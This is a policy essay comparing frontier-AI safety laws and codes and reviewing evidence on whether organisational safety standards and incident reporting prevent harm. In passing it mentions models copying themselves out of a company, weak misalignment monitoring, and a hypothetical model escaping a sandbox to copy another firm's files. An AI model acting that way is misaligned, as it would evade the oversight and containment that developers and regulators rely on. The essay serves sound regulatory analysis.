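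The wording of a framework is therefore very important, because vague promises make a developer safer in court, whatever its actual safety practices. Suppose a developer promises under the tenth topic to disconnect every sandbox from outside networks, and an engineer leaves a connection open. The company has broken its framework, and California can seek a fine. If the framework had promised only "appropriate containment", the state would have to prove that the sandbox was inappropriate, which is much harder and would require the state to have its own experts.

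The company must publish the framework on its website and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Neither version needs state approval.

The company must also produce a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model that it releases. The report covers basic facts such as intended uses, and a large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A model used only by the company's own staff needs no transparency report, because the duty begins with release to outsiders. Large developers partly cover such models in the summaries of internal-use risk that they send to the Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. But a developer can set another reasonable schedule by telling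 the Office in writing, and California exempts the summaries from its public records law.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or a large developer's compliance with its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

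The $1 million maximum penalty for breaking a framework also applies to a missing document, a misleading statement or an unreported incident. The clause that Kodama and Chen quote bases the amount on the severity of the violation, so the full sum is for the worst cases.

In Coglianese and Lazer's model, this is a small *P*₂. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that California counts as large, takes in $1 million, the maximum fine, in under 18 hours. If a promised safeguard would cost the company $10 million by delaying a launch, and the company estimates a one-in-four chance of paying the maximum fine for skipping it, the expected penalty is $250,000. One bad release could involve several violations, and a company caught breaking a published promise may also lose customers and staff. But the fine alone is too small to make a developer carry out an expensive plan.

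### What New York and Illinois add

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies California's ten topics almost word for word. The most important difference in its main clause is that a framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic. Courts or regulators will have to decide how much detail is enough, but a phrase such as "appropriate containment" would at least be harder to defend in New York than in California.

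New York has also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make rules under the RAISE Act, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client alert. The Act lets the office consider additional reporting and publication requirements, including requiring developers to send their frameworks to the state. New York could therefore ask for much more information without new legislation. The office probably could not use the same power to set a limit on risk or dictate a safeguard, because the additions the Act describes all concern information.

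A large developer also needs a current disclosure statement on file before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement names the company's contacts and major owners, and the company renews it every two years or when the facts change. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. Developers share the cost of running the office, which gives the regulator funding that does not depend on the state budget. A developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months, whereas in California it only has to give notice.

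Illinois also uses the ten topics but omits New York's phrase "in detail". Its main addition is a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and from making the auditor's pay depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking.

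The auditor's report must cover whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations and the reasons for them, and the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior people real authority over compliance. The lead auditor signs the report. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Even if these officials ask for more, the Act entitles them only to a version with permitted redactions, so the auditor may know considerably more than they do.

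The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that Illinois auditors will check companies against the companies' own standards. A developer that perfectly followed a weak framework would therefore pass. According to the Center, New York once had a similar audit requirement but dropped it in negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence.

Coglianese and Lazer also worry that private auditors have reasons to go easier on a client than a government inspector would. Illinois addresses the most obvious of these by banning payment that depends on the audit's result, but a developer can still choose a different auditor the next year. There are so few large developers to audit that losing one client would hurt, and an auditor that expects to be rehired may be slow to call a deviation material. However, a named auditor will sign the published report,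 and a later disaster could ruin that auditor's reputation. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before 2028, which would at least show them whether their frameworks are specific enough to audit.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code also relies on a plan written by the company, but it specifies far more about how the company must reach its decisions. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models, requires a developer first to identify a model's risks, including the four that the Code names. The developer then analyses each risk by testing the model, working through scenarios and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. Next it decides whether the risk is acceptable and, if not, adds safeguards and starts again.

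To decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, the developer defines risk tiers based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above anything the model has reached, so that the company considers the next danger before reaching it. The developer also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. It applies a safety margin to allow for weak tests, safeguards that people may get around and later gains in capability. A signatory may proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if it has found the risks acceptable.

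None of the state laws contains this last rule. Under SB 53, a developer can write a framework that lets it release a model regardless of test results, as long as it says so. A signatory of the EU Code must stop if its own criteria require it, and must justify those criteria to the AI Office. But the company still chooses the tiers and decides how much risk to accept, so the Code remains on the management-based side of the range.

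The parts on testing are more prescriptive. Kodama and Chen say that people testing a model should receive documentation, computing power, engineering help and suitable versions of the model, including one with minimal safety restrictions if it exists. The Code recommends giving them at least 20 business days of access before release. That is a long time in an industry where rivals may release several models in a season, and evaluators can cite the figure when a company wants to hurry. Developers should also use independent external evaluators for each new model, unless they can show that it is as safe as one they have already assessed.

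After release, a signatory must give an adequate number of outside researchers free access to its most capable models for testing. It may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules on matters such as user data, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

The Code requires a developer to set a security goal that specifies the kinds of attacker it intends to keep out, including non-state outside groups and insiders. Kodama and Chen point out that the Code counts a model copying itself out of the company as an insider threat. An appendix lists specific security measures, and a developer that departs from one must achieve the same objective by other means. The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing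 it.

The Code also covers staffing. A developer can satisfy the rule on responsibilities by following a suggested arrangement, in which a board committee oversees risk and one senior executive monitors it. That executive must not also run research or product development, since someone responsible for releasing a model is badly placed to argue against its release. The board must ensure that the people responsible for risk get enough staff, money, information and computing power. To show a healthy risk culture, a company might point to anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns, or to internal complaint channels that people use. These requirements are soft, and a determined company could satisfy them on paper, but no American statute requires as much.

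The European Commission also receives better information than the American states. Signatories give the AI Office their full, unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. By the time a model goes on the market, the Office should normally have a report explaining why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that conclusion would no longer hold. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can check some of the raw evidence themselves.

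| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's plan | Ten topics, no minimum content | The same ten, "in detail" | The same ten | A specified process for assessing and reducing risk |
| Duty to stop if risk is too high | Only if the company writes one | Only if the company writes one | Only if the company writes one | Yes, by the company's own criteria |
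| Outside checking | Company describes its approach | Company describes its approach | Yearly audit of compliance from 2028 | External evaluators for new models, with exceptions |
| What the authority receives | Summaries of internal-use risk | The same, plus a disclosure statement | The same as New York, plus a redacted audit report | Unredacted framework and model reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

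The table covers both how much the regulator specifies and how well anyone checks compliance, which are easy to confuse. Illinois specifies no more than California about how a developer should manage risk, but it checks more. New York asks for more detail but has no auditors.

None of the four requires a developer to get its plan approved before acting on it. When Coglianese and Lazer were writing, Canada approved fish processors' safety plans in advance and the United States did not, apparently because the American agency had too little money to review plans from so many plants. They suggest approval in advance where it is hard to specify what a good plan looks like, or where companies have reason to treat planning as a formality. Both conditions seem to hold for frontier AI, and there are only a few plans to review.

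It is difficult to find people who can judge developers' safety plans. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice expected it to apply to only 5 to 15 companies when they published it in 2025. Yet they wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and to recruit and pay more like the UK's AI Security Institute. Approval from officials who did not understand a plan could be worse than none, since the company could cite it after an accident.

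### ISO/IEC 42001

Companies can also adopt ISO/IEC 42001, a private standard that two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its use or development of AI. The organisation must assess its risks and the effects of its systems on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An accredited outside body can then certify the organisation. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had been certified.

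The standard is an almost pure form of management-based regulation, except that there is no regulator. It is meant for any organisation that works with AI, including a bank with a chatbot, so it contains nothing specific about biological weapons or models that evade control. A certificate is evidence that a developer has an orderly way of handling risk, but provides very little evidence about whether a particular model is safe to release.

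None of the three state laws names ISO/IEC 42001. It is relevant to the first of the ten topics, under which a developer describes how it incorporates international standards. A company could cite its certificate there, and an Illinois auditor might find the documentation useful. Under the EU's Code, signatories may be able to rely on international standards to the extent that these cover its provisions. But ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent of the Code's risk tiers or its rule against proceeding, so certification could not replace the Code.

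### When a company rewrites its own standard

The obvious weakness of a self-written standard is that the company can loosen it. The best-known case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first document of its kind from a major developer when it appeared in 2023. It originally committed Anthropic to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up. In February 2026 the company removed its commitments to unilateral pauses.

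Anthropic justified the change by arguing that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that such promises no longer made sense when competitors were racing ahead. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and committed the company to regular public reports on risk.

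A pause by a more careful company does not remove the danger if the danger comes from whichever company is least careful. This argument has merit, but it is also a good argument against letting each company set its own standard. A developer that writes its own rules knows that a rival may write weaker ones, and Anthropic has now given this as its reason for relaxing a promise. Only a rule that binds all developers would solve the problem Anthropic describes.

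California's law would have allowed the change. A developer that makes such a change to its statutory framework publishes the new text with a justification, and the state can then hold it only to the new text. Anthropic had already published a separate, shorter framework to comply with SB 53 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. There may be good practical reasons for having two documents. Coglianese and Lazer's model would also lead one to expect roughly this arrangement, with companies putting what they are sure of doing in the binding document and their more ambitious promises elsewhere when the law penalises them for breaking their own plans.

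The EU's Code limits this kind of loosening a little. A signatory must keep its framework at least "state-of-the-art" and record how and why it has changed. It cannot drop the rule against proceeding with unacceptable risks, because that rule is in the Code and not in the company's own text. Anthropic has signed the Code, so this commitment survived the February change. However, Anthropic still decides which risks are acceptable and could in principle withdraw its signature.

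Companies can also loosen a standard by how they interpret it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had classed as high-risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project read the company's framework as requiring special safeguards for any such model against misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently over long periods, and that this one had not shown that ability. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous but maintained that it had complied with the law.

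The dispute shows how hard a self-written standard is to enforce, whichever reading was better. The company that drafted the sentence was also the first to interpret it, and it had a product ready to launch. Coglianese and Lazer warned in 2003 that if a plan's criteria are too imprecise, inspectors cannot enforce them without being arbitrary. An Illinois auditor would at least have to take a position on such a sentence in a signed report.

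A company may also follow its framework and describe its risks honestly but have only thin evidence for its conclusion. Anthropic concluded in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, examined the evidence for this conclusion in a review published on 20 October 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave well.

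METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This agreement is uncomfortable because it rests on the model's limited capability, which the developer is working to increase, so the conclusion may be out of date within a model or two. A compliance audit would probably have missed the problem, because a report can meet every requirement of a framework and still fail to support its own conclusion. METR found the weakness because it assessed whether the evidence was good enough, and because Anthropic let it see more than the public could. Illinois auditors will also have access to unredacted documents, but their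 task is to check compliance. None of the three state laws requires an outsider to judge whether a developer's evidence supports its conclusions.

### The case for flexible standards

The best argument for letting companies write their own standards is that governments could not write better ones that would last. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, argues that AI changes so quickly that a government acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report proposes trusting companies, which have much of the technical expertise, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving public bodies the power to check. The disclosures should then help legislators write better rules.

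Coglianese and Lazer add some more general advantages of letting companies write their own rules. A prescriptive rule can keep an old method in use, since a company gains nothing from inventing a better safeguard if the law requires the old one. Managers are also more likely to think their own rules reasonable, and may follow them more willingly. The first advantage matters a lot in AI, where researchers are still inventing the basic methods of testing and containing models. A detailed rule on sandboxes from 2024 might well have been no use for large teams of AI agents working together.

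The defence justifies flexible methods much better than flexible limits. A developer may well know more than any official about how to keep a model inside a sandbox, but that does not mean it should decide how much risk to take with other people's lives, or be free to relax that limit when a competitor catches up. A legislature could set the limit itself and leave the methods to the company, and some proposals for state-set baselines would do something like this.

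A "trust but verify" approach also depends on verification. SB 53 gives California's officials summaries to read and the power to seek fines, but it provides no auditors and doesn't require anyone in the state government to judge whether a framework is good. Singer and colleagues accept that the law is only a first step and that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. They are well placed to know that experts are scarce, because by the time their report appeared in November 2026, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another had moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI.

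## Whether organisational standards prevent harm

The AI laws are too new, and the disasters they address too rare, for anyone to have measured their effect on harm. Researchers have measured the effects of similar rules in factories, on building sites and in hospitals, where people get hurt often enough for a change to be measurable. On the whole, organisational standards seem to reduce ordinary injuries there, but usually modestly, and much less when nobody checks anything except the paperwork.

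### Safe companies and safety certificates

Companies with safety certificates tend to have fewer injuries than those without. This is weak evidence that certification prevents injuries, because companies that are already well run can get certified more easily.

OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, publicly recognises workplaces with good safety management through its Voluntary Protection Programs, and it reports that members' injury rates are far below their industry averages. Levine (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, testimony to a congressional subcommittee, points out that a workplace needs a below-average injury rate to join. Suppose that 100 firms with average injury rates adopt the programme's methods, and that the methods have no effect. Injuries fluctuate from year to year, so after two years some of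 the firms will be below average by luck, and only those firms can join. The members will then have low injury rates that have fallen since they adopted the methods.

Researchers therefore try to separate selection, the tendency of safer companies to adopt a standard, from the standard's own effect. One common method compares changes instead of levels. Suppose that certified factories had 4 injuries per 100 workers before certification and 3 afterwards, while uncertified factories went from 5 to 4.6 over the same period. A customer comparing them now would see a gap of 1.6 injuries. But a gap of 1 existed before any of the factories had a certificate, so the method credits certification with only the remaining 0.6:

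(3 − 4) − (4.6 − 5) = −0.6

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, applied this method to OHSAS 18001, an international workplace safety management standard that required companies to have certain procedures but did not set a maximum injury rate. They combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with government injury data for American workplaces, and matched certified workplaces to similar uncertified ones. They found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, and that certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by an estimated 20 percent.

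This is good evidence that a management standard can do more than identify companies that were already safe. Its main weakness is the assumption that the two groups would have followed the same trend without certification. A factory might seek a certificate because it has just hired a manager who cares about safety, and that manager might have replaced the dangerous machines even without the certificate.

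An earlier study, *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014), followed 211 certified manufacturers listed on American stock markets. After certification, safety, sales growth, labour productivity and profits all improved relative to what was expected. The standard could conceivably have caused all these gains, but their breadth gives some reason to worry that the companies may simply have had better management. The gains were larger in companies with complex operations and with tight coupling between stages, where a fault at one stage quickly affects the next. Frontier AI has both features, so this finding is mildly encouraging.

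All of these companies volunteered. A compulsory standard would also cover companies that did not want it, and those companies may do as little as they can.

### Laws that require a plan

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) is the best-known study of compulsory planning. During the 1990s, 14 American states required manufacturers to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it. Bennear compared about 31,000 plants in states with and without these laws, before and after the laws took effect. Plants under the planning laws cut their toxic releases by roughly 30 percent more than other plants, and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. The effect seemed to fade after about six years.

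A 30 percent cut is large, given that the laws in states such as Massachusetts did not require companies to carry out their plans. But in Coglianese and Lazer's model, companies carry out profitable plans without being threatened, and many of these measures would have been profitable, since a company that wastes less of a chemical buys less of it. An AI developer may also find some cheap improvements by planning carefully, but the measures that matter most, such as delaying a release or withholding a dangerous capability, will usually cost it money. Bennear's result is therefore weak evidence that a developer would carry out the expensive parts of its plan.

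The data are also weakened by the fact that the plants reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a separate study of pollution-prevention programmes, also found strong evidence of an effect on toxic releases, but a working-paper version warns that closer monitoring can raise or lower the releases companies report, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. Some of the apparent improvement might therefore reflect changes in reporting rather than in actual releases. Pounds of chemicals are also an imperfect measure of harm, since some chemicals are far more toxic than others.

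California's Injury and Illness Prevention Program is closer to the AI laws in form. Since 1991, almost every employer in the state has had to write and follow a plan for finding hazards, correcting them, investigating injuries and training workers. *An Evaluation of the California Injury and Illness Prevention Program* (Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues, 2012), a study for the research organisation RAND, examined whether the rule had reduced injuries. The researchers covered manufacturing, transport, utilities, wholesale trade and health care, but had to leave out construction and farming.

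RAND first compared California with other states and found no sign that its rate of workplace deaths had improved after the rule took effect. It then looked at individual workplaces before and after inspections. When an inspector penalised an employer only for having no written plan, injuries did not fall. When the inspector found that the employer had failed to do something specific, such as train workers or investigate accidents, injuries fell by more than 20 percent over the next two years. Inspectors cited some violation of the rule in about a quarter of inspections, and four-fifths of those citations concerned only the missing document, so enforcement seemed to reduce injuries in only about 5 percent of inspections.

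State officials told Mendeloff and colleagues that inspectors often asked whether an employer had a written plan and went no further. Employers also had little reason to expect a visit, because the state inspected only 8,000 to 10,000 workplaces a year out of more than 700,000. Inspecting them all would have taken at least 70 years. In first-time inspections in the 2000s, inspectors found employers without a plan about as often as they had in inspections in the early 1990s.

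These results are uncertain because the fall in injuries narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not appear in a second set of injury data, which had gaps in its reporting. Recently penalised employers may also have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. Mendeloff called the effects "real, but not very large", as quoted in Medical Xpress' *Workplace safety program can reduce injuries if aggressively enforced, study finds* (2012).

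A later study of the building trades is more favourable. *The Impact of IIPP Policies on Statewide Injury Rates in U.S. Construction* (2014), published by the construction-safety research centre CPWR, used data on plumbers, electricians, painters and roofers in 41 states from 1982 to 2008. Where few workers belonged to unions, compulsory prevention programmes were associated with falls of 32 percent in total injuries and 38 percent in injuries that caused lost workdays. The effect shrank as union membership rose, possibly because unions already provided much of the same training.

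If this explanation is right, a compulsory standard helps most where companies are not already doing what it requires. The AI laws' requirement to write down a safety framework may therefore change little, because most of the few large developers they cover had one before any state required it.

The construction study also left out deaths, which matters for rare disasters. Mendeloff has argued that reported injuries and deaths can move in opposite directions. For example, a safety measure might turn some fatal falls into broken legs, so a safer site could report more injuries. The researchers thought it unlikely that the programmes had cut injuries while increasing deaths, but they could not rule it out from their data. They also had to estimate underreporting indirectly, from insurance premiums and the make-up of the workforce.

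### What an inspection adds

Inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has just been hurt there. Injuries tend to return to normal after an unusually bad year whether or not an inspector comes, so a before-and-after comparison makes inspections seem more effective than they are. California's regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect at random, which allowed researchers to avoid this problem.

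In a 2012 paper in *Science*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson compared 409 of these randomly inspected firms with 409 similar firms that the regulator could have inspected but did not. They used insurance claims instead of the injury logs that companies keep for OSHA, because an inspection often makes a company keep better logs and so seem more dangerous. Relative to the uninspected firms, injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The fall in injuries could plausibly have been as small as 2 percent. The researchers found no loss of jobs or sales, and some evidence that the benefit lasted at least five years.

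The researchers had to build the study's comparison group themselves because they did not have the list from which the regulator had drawn the firms. The common description of the study as a randomised trial is therefore slightly too generous. For the same reason, the US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review of the paper, rates its causal evidence as moderate, though it considers the comparison well done.

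The same three researchers later reached almost the same result with a federal programme, which makes it less likely that the first result was due to chance. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that each inspection OSHA allocated at random prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 percent. It also estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces where an inspection would help most.

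The inspected and uninspected firms had operated under the same safety law for years. If every firm had already been complying fully, inspectors would have had little to correct. The difference in injuries therefore measures how much harm a standard fails to prevent when nobody checks compliance.

An unchecked standard may still have some effect. Some companies follow the law anyway, and others follow it because an inspector might come. Levine acknowledges that the California comparison could not measure either effect, since both groups of firms faced the threat of inspection. But a standard that nobody will ever check lacks that threat. SB 53 comes uncomfortably close to this because it provides no auditors, though outsiders can at least compare a developer's published promises with its public conduct.

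### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist did very well in a trial, but the results were disappointing when a government required hospitals to use it. The surgical team goes through some of its 19 items aloud before anaesthesia, some before the first cut, and the rest before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Among other things, staff confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, check whether the patient has had antibiotics, and count the sponges.

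Haynes and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, recorded deaths and complications before and after eight hospitals in eight countries, rich and poor, adopted the checklist. In 2010, Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used the province's health records to compare the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with the three months after.

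| | Eight-hospital pilot | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Deaths almost halved in the pilot. In Ontario, the improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance, even though the study compared more than 200,000 operations. The 95 percent confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase. Ontario may therefore have had a worthwhile benefit that the study failed to confirm, but any benefit was almost certainly much smaller than in the pilot.

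One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals implemented the checklist poorly. They reported using it in nearly every operation, but these were self-reports, and a nurse can tick a box without the surgeon listening. In the pilot hospitals, local leaders introduced the checklist and trained staff to use it. Ontario required hospitals to report that they were using it, which is much easier than changing how surgeons and nurses talk to each other.

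Selection could also have contributed. The pilot hospitals had agreed to join a safety project, so their staff may have been unusually willing to change. Some of these hospitals also had more room to improve. Ontario's patients were less likely to die to begin with, but the two groups of patients differed in other ways, so the percentages can't be used to rank the hospitals fairly.

Alternatively, the checklist may not have caused all of the improvement seen in the pilot. The pilot had no comparison group, so Haynes and colleagues could not rule out that surgery was already getting safer for other reasons. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew researchers were recording complications. Ontario's study had no separate comparison group either, but an existing trend towards safer surgery would have made the checklist look better there, so correcting for one would make the result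 even more disappointing.

A Norwegian trial helps distinguish between these explanations. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two hospitals in a random order, so departments still waiting for it served as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9 percent of operations to 11.5 percent. Deaths also fell, but that drop could have been due to chance. Since a general trend would have affected the waiting departments too, the checklist itself probably prevented complications.

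Weak implementation is therefore the most likely reason for most of the gap between the pilot and Ontario, though the pilot probably also overestimated the benefit. In AI regulation, a state can readily require developers to write down how they review a model before release, and can count how many have done so, but it would find it much harder to make the reviewers ask awkward questions or to make executives listen to them.

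### Hospital accreditation

Accreditation covers the whole hospital instead of one procedure, which makes it more like the AI frameworks. Research on it has also produced one of the most discouraging results. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) examined about 4.2 million Medicare admissions at 4,400 hospitals. Private organisations had accredited 3,337 of the hospitals, and state agencies had inspected the other 1,063.

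Among patients admitted for 15 common medical conditions, 10.2 percent died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6 percent at state-inspected ones. This difference was not statistically significant at the strict threshold the researchers had set because they were making several comparisons. Death rates after surgery were the same in both groups. Slightly fewer medical patients were readmitted at accredited hospitals, but patients rated the state-inspected hospitals a little higher.

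Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality. This is a little too strong, because their data were compatible with a reduction of 0.4 percentage points, or four lives for every thousand patients. More importantly, all the hospitals had to meet federal standards and were inspected, so the study compared two kinds of inspector. It could show that private accreditation was no great improvement on state inspection, but not what would happen to patients if nobody inspected hospitals.

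The two groups of hospitals also differed greatly. Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objects that 93 percent of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds. Lam and colleagues adjusted for size, location and how ill the patients were, but adjustment works poorly when one group contains few hospitals like those in the other. Pellegrini also counts 170 published studies of accreditation or certification, of which 135 were favourable and 4 negative.

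That count is weaker evidence than it appears because, as Lam and colleagues note, many of the studies measured whether hospitals followed procedures that the accreditors themselves check. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported a benefit, five found none, and no study found harm overall. But some of the favourable studies compared hospitals by how closely they complied with the standards. A hospital with good managers and enough nurses will probably do better at both compliance and patient care, so those advantages could explain much of the difference.

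Which private body accredits a hospital seems to matter little. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (2026) compared hospitals under two American accreditors on 24 measures and found a significant difference on one, deaths from heart failure. Chance alone would produce about one significant difference in 24 comparisons at the usual threshold.

The Joint Commission inspects hospitals for accreditation without announcing its visits, so patients admitted during a visit should be much like those admitted a few weeks earlier or later. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (PSNet, 2018) summarises a study by Barnett and colleagues that made this comparison at 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012. Slightly fewer patients died when they were admitted during a visit.

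Staff apparently took more care while someone was watching, and at least part of the improvement did not last. This is hard to reconcile with Levine and colleagues' finding that a factory inspection reduced injuries for years, unless the two kinds of inspection change different things. A machine guard stays in place after the inspector leaves, but a nurse's extra attention may not. If that explains the difference, an audit of an AI developer would have a more lasting effect when it led to a technical change, such as cutting off a sandbox's internet access, than when it relied on staff staying alert.

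### From common injuries to rare disasters

Almost all of this evidence concerns harms that happen often. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which investigates accidents, commissioned *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012) to find out whether these systems also prevent the rare, severe accidents that worry airlines and railways. The FAA requires American airlines to have systems of this kind.

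Thomas searched 2,009 articles and found 37 that measured an effect on safety. Most concerned ordinary workplace injuries, three were about aviation, and none was about railways. Eighteen of the 37 relied entirely on survey answers about safety, and often the same people answered about both the system and its results. Only one was a randomised trial, and it did not measure injuries.

Thomas wrote in the review's summary that safety management systems appear to reduce accidents in high-risk industries, and some of the studies found fewer accidents at certified companies. But this evidence is mostly about smaller accidents, and Thomas was much more doubtful about severe ones in the body of the review. Only four studies had compared such systems with objective records in industries at risk of disaster, and their results were inconsistent. Thomas concluded that even the latest research did not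 adequately show whether the systems worked.

Two of those four studies directly address whether findings about small harms also apply to large ones. Hurst and colleagues (1996) used a standard audit to score safety management at hazardous sites in Europe, and the scores did not predict either injuries to workers or accidental releases of dangerous substances. Elliott and colleagues (2008) found only weak evidence that American companies with fewer everyday injuries also had fewer serious chemical accidents.

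An organisation may reduce common injuries without reducing the risk of a major accident. Handrails and protective gloves, for example, do not affect the pressure inside a tank. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, later concluded that BP had mistaken its improving record on personal injuries for evidence that its processes were safe. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it took a fall in rude or inaccurate answers as a sign that its models were less likely to help with a biological weapon.

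Thomas does not think that the lack of evidence justifies abandoning safety management. He argues that some measures, such as investigating an accident to prevent the next one, hardly need a randomised trial, and notes that parachutes have never had one. This is a fair defence of individual measures with an obvious mechanism, but it is less convincing for a whole system, because Thomas found no agreement among the studies on which parts mattered. He also warns that companies keep adding components and rarely remove any, which may dilute effort on the important ones. A developer that gave equal attention to each of California's ten framework topics could dilute its effort in the same way.

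More than a decade after that review, the question remains open in aviation. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) is now conducting its *Safety study into the limitations in the application of safety management systems*, because several of its recent investigations found significant problems in how airlines used these systems. The Bureau still says the systems are widely credited with making flying safer, and it wants to document where they commonly fail.

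Even if the effects measured in factories carried over in full, the risk of catastrophe would remain high. Ten developers with independent risks of 2 percent a year, as in the earlier example of weak rules, would have about a 64 percent chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. A standard that cut each developer's risk by a fifth, as certification did for workplace injuries, would lower that chance only to about 55 percent. A reduction of that size is valuable for common injuries, but a government that took the 2 percent seriously would need something far more effective.

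The evidence about how companies behave does carry over to AI developers. Mendeloff and colleagues found that a missing document mattered less than missing training, and Levine and colleagues found that inspections improved safety at companies already subject to the rules. Neither result depends on the harm being a workplace injury. There is no obvious reason to expect AI developers to be better than other companies at following plans that nobody checks, and commercial pressure to release models quickly is a reason to expect them to be worse.

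In their California evaluation, Mendeloff and colleagues also suggested a better way to check safety plans. Inspectors would keep looking for specific hazards and, on finding one, ask the manager how the company's plan had allowed it. Similarly, an auditor who found an open connection in an AI developer's sandbox could require the developer to close it and explain why its own reviews had missed it. This would test the developer's framework against an actual failure without waiting for a catastrophe.

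## How incident reporting works and whether it prevents harm

An auditor can detect an open connection in a sandbox only if it is open during the audit. Incident reporting covers the time between audits, provided that the company notices and reports its failures.

### The steps from event to warning

Suppose a model under test finds an open connection and copies files from another company's server. An engineer or a monitoring program has to notice (detection). Someone has to realise that the law covers the event and that it is more than a bug (recognition), and the company has to tell the authority (notification). Officials must decide how urgent the report is compared with others (triage). Someone must find out why the connection was open and why the model used it (investigation), and the developer must fix the cause (correction). Other developers may have the same weakness, so someone should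 also tell them (warning).

The first three steps determine how many reports the authority receives:

reports = events × P(detected) × P(recognised) × P(sent)

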